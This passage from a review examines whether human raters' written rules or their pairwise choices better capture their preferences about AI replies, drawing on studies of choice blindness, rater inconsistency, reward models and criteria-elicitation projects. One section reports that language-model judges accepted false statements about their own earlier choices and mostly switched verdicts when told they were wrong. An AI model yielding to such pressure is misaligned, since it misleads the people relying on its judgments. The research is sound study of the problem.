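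Those 38 people probably chose the worse lottery because they didn't see that it was worse. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 students different lotteries in a simple list that made the better one obvious, nobody chose the worse one.

In any reconciliation test, a person who keeps their choice may be standing by it, or may not have understood the conflict. Raters could misunderstand the conflict when the rule is a rubric of ten weighted items and one reply wins by a single point because of item seven. Before counting a rater's answer, a researcher would need to ask the rater to explain in their own words why the rule picks the other reply.

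### Principles of fairness

Few people have strong feelings about branch independence, but many argue about how income should be distributed. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to principles for comparing income distributions. Each of 2,295 people in Britain saw one principle and its opposite, and decided whether to sign up for either. They then chose between eight pairs of distributions, knowing that one of their decisions could determine what ten strangers were paid. Half of the participants could then resolve up to three of the conflicts between their principles and their choices.

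With these rules, people usually dropped the principle and kept the choice.

| Principle | Which distribution it picks | Signed up at first | Still signed up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | The one with the higher lowest income | 50% | 10% |
| Utilitarian | The one with the larger total | 48% | 14% |
| Gini | The one with smaller gaps relative to the average | 28% | 5% |
| Leaky-bucket transfer | The one that gives more to a poorer person, even if the total shrinks | 41% | 13% |
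| Efficient transfer | The one that moves money from richer to poorer with none lost | 54% | 35% |

Suppose one programme pays nine people 2,000 a month each and a tenth person 1,000, while another pays the nine 4,000 each and the tenth 950. Someone who endorsed a principle of helping the worst-off may still decide that 50 a month for one person isn't worth 2,000 a month for each of the others. They also care about the total, which the principle left out, so their choice isn't a mistake.

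Andersson and colleagues explain the contrast with lotteries by arguing that a person can accept all the axioms of rational choice together, whereas principles of justice compete with one another. People kept efficient transfer most often, and it is also the principle that requires the least sacrifice, since the total stays the same.

The table probably exaggerates how completely people changed their minds. Someone who had three conflicts and dropped the principle in only one counts as having dropped it. Andersson and colleagues also designed the pairs to provoke conflicts. Participants could only accept or reject a principle, although earlier experiments had found that people like combinations, such as raising the total while keeping the lowest income above some floor.

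A study of population ethics, which asks how to compare societies of different sizes and levels of happiness, had a similar result. In Schönegger and Grodeck's *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (2022), 600 people endorsed as many principles as they liked, then judged cases that might conflict with them. In each conflict, they could revoke the principle, revise their judgment or keep both. Andersson and colleagues report that participants were more likely to revoke the principle than to revise the judgment.

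A single case can weaken people's belief in a moral principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which the great majority judged it wrong to do what would produce the most good overall, contrary to a utilitarian principle they otherwise strongly endorsed. (Philosophers' usual example of such a conflict is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for organs.) After considering the dilemma, people believed in the principle less, and the effect was still present several hours later.

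That effect lasted longer than a passing reaction would. But participants only rated how strongly they agreed with the principle, and didn't have to choose between it and their judgment of the case. Their lower ratings may also overstate how much of the principle they rejected. Someone who thinks the surgeon should let the healthy patient live could keep the principle and add an exception for killing. If they can only rate the principle as it stands, their exception looks like general doubt. A developer who shows raters one extreme test case just before they review their rules could therefore lead them to weaken rules that work well almost everywhere.

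### A principle for an AI, chosen blind

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) probably comes closest to testing a rule for an AI in this way. The veil of ignorance is Rawls's idea that people should choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In the game version, the group's members harvested trees, and some had much denser fields than others. The assistant could focus on raising the group's total harvest or on helping the worst-off members.

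People who chose without knowing their own position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off, and more likely to cite fairness as a reason. In a later round, participants knew how the assistant would affect them, and some stood to gain by switching principles. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their original choice than those who had known it from the start.

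This is evidence that people can keep a rule even when they have a reason to abandon it, and that the conditions under which they choose the rule affect whether they keep it. But the participants' reason to abandon the rule was self-interest. Unlike the café rater, they weren't shown a particular act by the assistant that followed the principle but seemed wrong.

Rules that raters write in advance are somewhat like rules chosen behind a veil of ignorance, because the rater doesn't yet know which users or replies the rule will affect. This advantage isn't unique to spec-first elicitation, since a paid rater comparing two replies about someone else's café has no stake in the answer either. The veil should matter more when users judge replies they received themselves, because they may be annoyed at being told that their plan won't work.

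A laboratory experiment, summarised in *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, a page from the Swiss distance-learning university UniDistance, prompted people to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they made choices. Their choices became less selfish but more polarised, since some people's ideal was equality and others' was efficiency. If raters respond the same way, reflection may bring each person's choices closer to their own rules while moving the raters further apart.

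### From lotteries to replies

Whether a choice breaks transitivity is a matter of logic that a participant can't reasonably dispute, but the café rater can reasonably dispute whether their choice broke their rule. The gentle reply did suggest taking another look at the estimates, and the rater might say that this counts as naming the problem. Researchers testing a rule about AI conduct therefore have to get the rater to agree that the choice conflicts with the rule. Otherwise they may be testing their own reading of the rule, or an AI judge's.

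Exceptions are a bigger difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants to sign up only for rules that would always be best for them. People who write "be frank" seldom mean always. And in every experiment here that let people resolve a conflict between a rule and a case, they could keep the rule or drop it but couldn't rewrite it. A café rater who wanted to add "unless it would sound contemptuous" would have had to drop the frankness rule or leave the conflict standing, and would have ended up in the same column as someone who no longer cared about frankness. With rules as loose as those people write for an AI, this would probably happen often, so a test without an option to amend would make the rules look worse than they are. (Raters' criteria also tend to change while they grade, which is a reason to offer that option more than once.)

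The researchers also wrote all the rules, and participants only chose whether to accept them. Some accepted both an axiom and its opposite, which shows that accepting a rule can mean little. Raters who put a rule into their own words may understand it better and be more reluctant to give it up, but they may also be more stubborn about a rule they phrased badly. These experiments didn't test which of these happens.

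With those differences in mind, the results suggest that raters would treat some rules for an AI like axioms and others like principles of fairness. Some rules only require consistency. For example, a rater should pick the same reply whichever side of the screen it appears on, and shouldn't mark down advice because the user supports a party the rater opposes. If raters could easily see that they had broken a rule like this, most would probably correct the choice.

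Rules about frankness, caution or brevity weigh one good thing against another, as the Rawlsian and utilitarian principles do. When such a rule conflicts with a choice, raters would more often keep the choice, or rewrite the rule if allowed. The café conflict is of this kind, so the best guess is that the rater would stand by the gentle reply, or at least refuse to follow the frankness rule as written. This is only a guess, because it applies results about incomes to advice about a café.

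Transitivity falls between the two, and developers already build it into reward models. A reward model gives each reply one score, so it can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Training removes this cycle, which is fine if the rater made a mistake, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants probably had. But the rater may have reasons for the cycle, as the people avoiding regret did. A rater might reject one reply for its tone, another for an omission and the third for its length, because each comparison made a different flaw obvious. A developer who finds such a cycle could show the rater all three replies at once and ask whether they want to change any of their choices before using them to train the reward model.

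## How stable are raters' judgments of AI answers?

A reconciliation test assumes that raters would recognise their earlier choice, know why they made it, and probably make it again. Psychologists have found that people often don't notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Other researchers have asked people the same question several times and received different answers. Studies of AI feedback now report similar problems. These problems give developers good reason to distrust a single judgment, though less reason than the headline figures suggest.

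### Explaining a choice you didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photo and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the researchers used a card trick to swap in the rejected photo. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, according to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

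People can also fail to notice when their stated moral and political opinions have been reversed, and can end up defending the opposite view. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people in Sweden rate how far they agreed with 12 statements. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden slip of paper had come off, revealing reversed versions of some statements next to their original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor emails on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should. The experimenters asked participants to explain three of their answers, including two that had been reversed. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

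People in this experiment were no better at noticing reversals of general principles than of concrete issues, so its findings on choice blindness don't clearly favour written rules. They spontaneously noticed 34% of the reversals on principles and 49% of those on current issues. The difference disappeared once Hall and colleagues accounted for politically active people, who were especially good at noticing reversals on current issues. However, the experimenters had written the principles, and raters might recognise their own rules more reliably.

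In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, a page then showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply the worker had rejected. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (91% went undetected), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four.

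One worker chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for being "specific and accurate". Wu used language models to sort all 200 reasons by which reply they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't the reply they chose | 18 | 9% |
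| A reason that fits the reply they really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the reply they rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to fit either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 reasons that fit the rejected reply show that people can sincerely give a specific reason that had nothing to do with their choice. The reasons workers wrote after undetected swaps were also about as long as those they wrote for real choices, and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't easily tell the two apart.

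This is also a problem for rules that developers infer from raters' reasons. If the café rater chose the gentle reply but a page told them they had picked the blunt one, they might write that it gets straight to the biggest problem. A developer could turn this into a rule favouring frankness. In ordinary work nobody swaps the replies, so a rater's reason will at least describe the reply they chose. But the rater may still be inventing it, and over a third of the reasons in Wu's experiment were too vague to turn into a rule.

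A worker who missed a swap may still have had a preference and may still endorse the original choice. In 69 of the 182 undetected swaps (38%), the reason the worker gave matched the reply they had really chosen, not the one on the screen. These workers were probably writing from memory without rereading, which suggests that they did have a reason for their choice. Others may have noticed something odd and carried on, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. People can also forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they picked, yet pick the same one again if they see both. Asking the workers to choose again would have been a more direct test, but Wu didn't do this.

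Hall and colleagues pointed out that if an attitude is real only when the person notices someone reversing it, then about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even on statements they had rated at the extreme end of the scale.

The 91% isn't an error rate for training data either, because developers record the original choice, which Wu's trick didn't affect. But it suggests that if a researcher running a reconciliation test shows raters the wrong earlier choice by mistake, most of them may not say so. The mistake could also change their minds. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for the swapped-in option seconds later. A researcher can reduce this risk by showing both replies and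 asking for a fresh choice before revealing the earlier one.

AI judges can also accept a false statement about which reply they chose. Wu had 15 language models choose between replies, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other reply. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. Most could check the reasoning they had written earlier in the conversation. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasoning, four models accepted the false statement much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

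Open disagreement had a far larger effect. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but told it the other reply was much better, the typical model switched to that reply 91% of the time. These models are older, so current rates may differ. Also, a developer who uses an AI judge to apply a rater's rule normally asks for one verdict and doesn't argue with it.

### Choosing again on another day

Showing people the same pair again on another day is a simpler way to check whether they have a steady preference. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed responses from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a different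 layout each time.

On the three of six pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided people, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. At 86%, two answers from the same person to the same pair will match about 76% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the divided pairs, people took roughly 12 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, compared with 9 when they gave it. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so asking "are you sure?" straight away wouldn't have caught most of the changes. People wavered most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. They may have been nearly indifferent, in which case neither answer was a mistake.

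When raters waver, their choices can conflict with their rule even on pairs where their usual choice follows it. Suppose a rater's usual choice fits their rule in 170 of 200 pairs, and they depart from their usual choice 14% of the time. They will produce about 50 conflicts, but in 24 of them their usual choice would have followed the rule. This estimate is high, because raters hardly ever waver on pairs with an obvious winner. Still, researchers should repeat the conflict cases before asking a rater to reconcile them. Otherwise, they may conclude that the rater prefers the rule to choices the rater wouldn't have made again anyway.

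In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder pairs. Some also changed their approach, and about half belonged to groups that relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on.

Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. They recommend collecting reasons too, because choices alone can't show which was happening. Wu's results suggest that collecting reasons won't be enough unless researchers check them against new choices.

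People who choose consistently may still give an inaccurate account of what influenced their choices. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The scores matched their choices least in the groups with the steadiest answers, apparently because people in those groups relied on a few features but said more mattered. The differences between groups were only borderline significant and didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

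Allocating kidneys is very different from judging chatbot replies, and the people in these studies had no stake in the outcome. The studies also measured only the stability of choices. No participants wrote a set of rules and then wrote them again a week later, so we don't know whether a rater's rules are more stable than their choices.

### When the same reply gets 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. These are ratings, not pairwise choices. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent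 in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both rates probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, and in the rest the rater may have liked one reply more. In PluriHarms, the 673 cases came from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought people should score the two prompts differently in four of those pairs. The other three pairs are a better test because their prompts ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In those pairs, a person's two scores were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

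Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no opinion to report) | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
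| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, not 57% of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the table leaves out everyone who scored a repeated reply consistently. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a routine greeting, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

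A rater's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. A rater might score the blunt café reply 40 and the gentle one 60 on Monday, then score them 65 and 85 on Friday. Both scores rose by 25 points, but the rater would pick the gentle reply on both days. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, though a forced choice between two equally good greetings would hide that the rater has no preference.

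### Scoring two answers and choosing between them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual AI answers and choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. In 500 comparisons by people, the scores and choices gave the same result only 41% of the time.

Most of the mismatches involved ties. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This isn't much of a contradiction, since two answers can both deserve a score of 6 even if one is slightly better. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of comparisons. That is still a lot, since it is roughly a third of the 42% or so in which both methods picked a winner.

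In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. But the dense answer scored low when rated alone, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions. This fits Hsee's finding that people weigh features differently when they see options together. However, different people seem to have scored and compared the answers in this example, so some of the reversals may be disagreements between raters rather than changes of mind.

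The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. People then compared these selections with answers from a reference model. When they judged by choosing, the choice-trained selections won 45% of the time, the score-trained ones 39%, and unselected answers 34%. When they judged by scoring, the score-trained selections improved on the unselected answers by 5 points and the choice-trained ones by 4.3, a difference too small to show which was better. So asking people to choose between the outputs of a model trained on raters' rules and one trained on their choices may favour the model trained on choices.

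### When do errors average out?

If individual raters' errors are random, they largely cancel out over thousands of judgments, and the majority will still favor the right reply. But the errors make that majority look smaller than it is. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer the gentle café reply on reflection, and every rater has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one by accident. Then 62% will choose the gentle reply (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Adding more raters would not correct this, and the score gap in the reward model would be 0.49 instead of 0.85.

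*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions may bias raters. It doesn't test this with new data, but it makes a general statistical point. If something pushes many raters' errors in the same direction, averaging over more raters doesn't remove the bias, even if they all work independently. For example, suppose 55% of raters would prefer the blunt reply on reflection, but a quarter of that 55% pick the gentle one because it's longer. Only 41% will choose the blunt reply, and adding raters will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 55%.

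The reworded prompts in PluriHarms include an example of each kind of error. One pair asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the nuclear reactor pair, 24% of people were that inconsistent, but the averages were about 15 points apart, at 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging removed the effect of wording for the app but not for the reactor, assuming the two reactor requests are equally harmful.

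Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and measured how much each person's scores varied within a group, relative to how much that person's scores varied overall. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

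The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing less consistent raters. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues simulate panels of five raters and report that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these 28 changes, removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

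The filtered verdicts also may not be better. The measure of inconsistency compared verdicts on different prompts about the same type of harm, rather than on repeated questions. Those prompts can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones may look inconsistent, and filtering could remove people with a considered, more permissive view. The result shows that the two groups' differences don't cancel out, so a developer who filters raters also changes whose standards the model learns.

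Developers may not notice wrong labels by checking a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two model types. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller type and 33% for the larger. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 replies was no better than picking at random, even though the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more replies.

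The choice of labels to reverse mattered even more. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, the reward models kept most of what they had learned. When Wu reversed the 30% with the closest scores, they lost nearly all of it. Boerstler and colleagues found that people waver most on close calls, but an unsure rater would still get about half of them right by chance, whereas Wu reversed them all. Wu's test is closer to what would happen if raters shared a habit, such as picking the longer reply whenever they couldn't decide, and that habit usually led them to the reply they would reject on reflection.

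## How far do rankings and written criteria agree when both are collected?

Researchers have rarely collected both rules and choices from the same people, and have almost never asked those people which represents them better. The study that came closest to a direct comparison took place at a food charity and did not involve chatbots. OpenAI has since collected rankings and written criteria for AI answers from about a thousand people, but did not ask them to choose between the two.

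### Which model represents you?

412 Food Rescue, an American charity, passes donated food to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its staff used to decide case by case who got each donation, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipients to design an algorithm that would recommend where each donation should go. Each participant got a model of their own views, and the models would vote on every donation.

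Participants built one model by making choices. In an hour-long session, they saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and picked which of the two should get the food. The descriptions gave facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Lee and colleagues then fitted a weight to each factor, using a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry.

Participants built the other model by stating rules that gave points to different levels of the same factors. A very poor neighbourhood might earn 30 points and a long drive none, and the recipient with the most points would get the donation. Participants tried their rules on three to five pairs and adjusted them. The rules were explicit and general, but participants wrote them after making dozens of choices, so this wasn't spec-first elicitation.

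Before the final session, participants made choices on 50 new pairs. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every pair where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants then picked the model that best represented their thinking. This procedure combines parts of a reconciliation test and a delegation test, since participants saw the conflicts and knew that the model they picked would vote on their behalf. But they had to accept or reject each model as a whole instead of settling the conflicts one at a time.

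Of the 15 participants who finished, ten picked the model learned from their choices and five picked their rules. If everyone had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

The learned models also predicted the 50 new choices better, averaging 83% accuracy against 78% for the rules among the 14 participants with complete results. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, the rules were more accurate for three, and the two tied for one. But this test favours the learned model, because it counts every conflict between a rule and a choice as a mistake in the rule. Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which kind of model is more accurate, because their sample was small.

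Many who chose the learned model said it reflected their current thinking because they had built it last. Others found its weighting more nuanced than their own rules, which often had abrupt steps. Four of the five who chose their rules thought the rules were better at including what mattered and leaving out what didn't. The learned models had picked up patterns these people disagreed with; for example, a model might keep adding weight as an organisation got larger.

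The fifth person kept his rules even though they matched only 76% of his new choices, while the learned model matched 90%. He didn't trust the choices themselves and thought policy should come from defined principles rather than case-by-case decisions, so the model's higher accuracy gave him no reason to prefer it.

A decision-maker at the charity wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but her choices depended more on practical matters like travel time, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond that kind of thinking, but she picked the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. She and the man who kept his rules had both looked closely at how their rules differed from their choices, and they disagreed about which to trust.

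Lee and colleagues suggest that stating rules encourages abstract, idealistic thinking, while comparing recipients brings in emotion and practical constraints. Several participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, and one called writing rules "robotic". This fits the evidence that people construct many of their preferences as they answer.

The result doesn't clearly favour choices, because 13 participants made another 50 to 100 choices after writing their rules, to retrain the learned model. One volunteer had at first favoured larger organisations in some pairs and smaller ones in others. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then tried to apply this consistently in the new choices. The retrained model was therefore influenced by a decision made while writing rules. Nobody knows how many people would have picked a model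 trained only on their first 40 to 50 choices.

Both models also used the same short list of factors, which made them easy to compare. A reply's tone is much harder to put on a scale than a travel time. A participant who thought the charity should consider a factor not on the list couldn't express that by picking X or Y. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper about algorithms that assign students to schools, argues more broadly that collecting individual preferences can hold back progress towards social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

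### A thousand rankings and OpenAI's Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings with the company's Model Spec, a set of rules that they hadn't written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, and rated some criteria for a good reply. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT‑5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies. The participants didn't read the Spec themselves.

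People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was particularly high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This figure doesn't show how well people's choices fit their own rules, because OpenAI's staff wrote the Spec. It may not even show how well the choices fit the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Even without the Spec, a model trained that way might rank replies much as people do. To find out how much the Spec contributed, OpenAI would have to compare the model's rankings with and without it.

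OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to people's rankings. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

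OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals. It says that checking whether a general change reflects people's judgments of particular conversations would require going back to ask them about the change and its effects. That would be close to a reconciliation test, except that the rule would be inferred from participants' rankings instead of written by them.

Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which people ranked without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. Someone might reasonably prefer an erotic story to a refusal when considering only the adult who asked for it, but might reject a rule that permits erotica for everyone who uses the model. This makes the disagreements over speech hard to interpret. People may want a more permissive Spec, or they may have been answering a narrower question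 than what the Spec should allow for all users.

### Criteria written after the ranking

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used a set of written criteria from the same study to predict people's rankings. After ranking the four replies to a prompt, each participant rated six possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also add and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

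Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" or a request to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version of the dataset keeps all of these criteria, including those that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

Under the full version, a reply earns points for each criterion it meets. The points equal the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 8, it is worth 8 × 2 = 16 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 is worth 10 points, so one person can have more than 60% as much influence as 16 people. The core version scores a reply by the share of criteria it meets.

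To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues wrote two new versions of the highest-ranked reply to each of 140 prompts, one to meet more of the criteria and the other to be more helpful and clear in general. The three replies were then ranked by 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new.

| Replies compared | What the scores had to match | Full criteria | Core criteria |
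|---|---|---|---|
| Three replies in the follow-up | Each person's choice within a pair | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| Three replies in the follow-up | The crowd's average ranking | 75% | 76% |
| Four replies in the original study | The crowd's average ranking | 61% | 58% |

The first two rows differ because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. If 70% of people prefer one reply in every pair, and the criteria favour the more popular reply in 75% of pairs, the criteria will match an individual's choice 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. Even criteria that always favoured the more popular reply would match only 70% of individual choices.

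The lower figure is therefore best compared with the agreement between raters, which Hitzig and colleagues measured as how often two people judging the same pair picked the same winner. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters split 70–30 on every pair. Two raters would then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so criteria that match 60% of choices would predict a person's choice slightly better than another person's choice would. Real splits vary from pair to pair, but on prompts selected because people disagree about them, a score of just over 60% doesn't show that people ignore the criteria they write.

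The 75% figure also needs careful interpretation because one of the three replies was a rewrite designed to meet the criteria. The follow-up therefore partly tested whether adding things that other people asked for makes people like a good reply better. The original replies were a harder test. A language model wrote them by simulating different opinions about the ideal answer, so choosing between them often meant choosing between values. On those replies, the criteria matched the crowd's order in only about 60% of pairs, even though participants had rated the criteria right after reading the replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of replies are too different for a straightforward comparison. Still, the criteria may be more useful for improving a reply than for deciding which viewpoint it should take.

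Participants wrote criteria for one prompt at a time, after reading and ranking four replies, so none of this is spec-first elicitation. Some may have written criteria to justify the ranking they had just made, as Wu's workers justified even replies they hadn't chosen. The six criteria they were given may also have suggested what to look for. Both effects should make the criteria fit the rankings better than rules written in advance would.

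The results also describe participants as a group rather than individually. A participant's criteria could match their own ranking perfectly and conflict with everyone else's. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both have positive average ratings. When the pooled criteria fail to predict the pooled ranking, people may be contradicting themselves or disagreeing with each other. Comparing each person's ratings with their own ranking would distinguish these explanations.

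### Working out the rules from the choices

Some researchers infer criteria from people's choices instead of asking for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the choices and searches for a short list of at most *n* principles that would lead an AI judge to make the highest percentage of the same choices.

Their method has five steps. First, for each of many pairs, a language model is given both replies and the rater's choice, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Second, software groups similar principles. Third, it keeps one from each group. Fourth, the language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and records which reply the principle favours, or that it doesn't apply. Fifth, the method discards principles that rarely apply or that too often favour the reply the rater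 rejected, and keeps those with the best balance of right over wrong answers.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between AI replies. They inferred the principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. On the original choices, GPT‑4o matched people about as often with the principles as when told only to pick the better output. Because a capable judge can predict ordinary choices well without any rules, OpenAI's 80% is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

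When Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice, so that the worse reply counted as the better one, GPT‑4o matched 27% of the choices without principles and 66% with them. So the method can capture preferences that the judge doesn't follow by default. It also produced different principles for different groups of people. One group in the PRISM dataset seemed to favour concise replies, while another often wanted more detail.

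Hardly any rater would write some of the inferred principles. In a search for bias, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and matched the person's choice in 57% of those. A principle of choosing numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs in AlpacaEval, but matched 73% of the choices in those pairs.

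Findeis and colleagues emphasise that these principles don't show how anyone made their choices. People may prefer a long reply because it answers more of the question, so a rule favouring completeness might fit their choices as well as one favouring length. They still think it's worth knowing that the data fits a bad rule, since a reward model trained on it may learn that rule instead of the good one.

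### One list of rules, several verdicts

Some of the same researchers were more critical in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict.

Suppose the list for the café replies asks for the reply that names the most serious problem first, the more polite reply, and the more encouraging reply. The first principle favors the blunt reply and the other two favor the gentle one. If the principles count equally, the gentle reply wins. If the principle that best predicts the rater's past choices takes priority, and that is the first one, the blunt reply wins. An AI judge given the list could pick either. A rater might accept all three principles and still object to how someone combined them.

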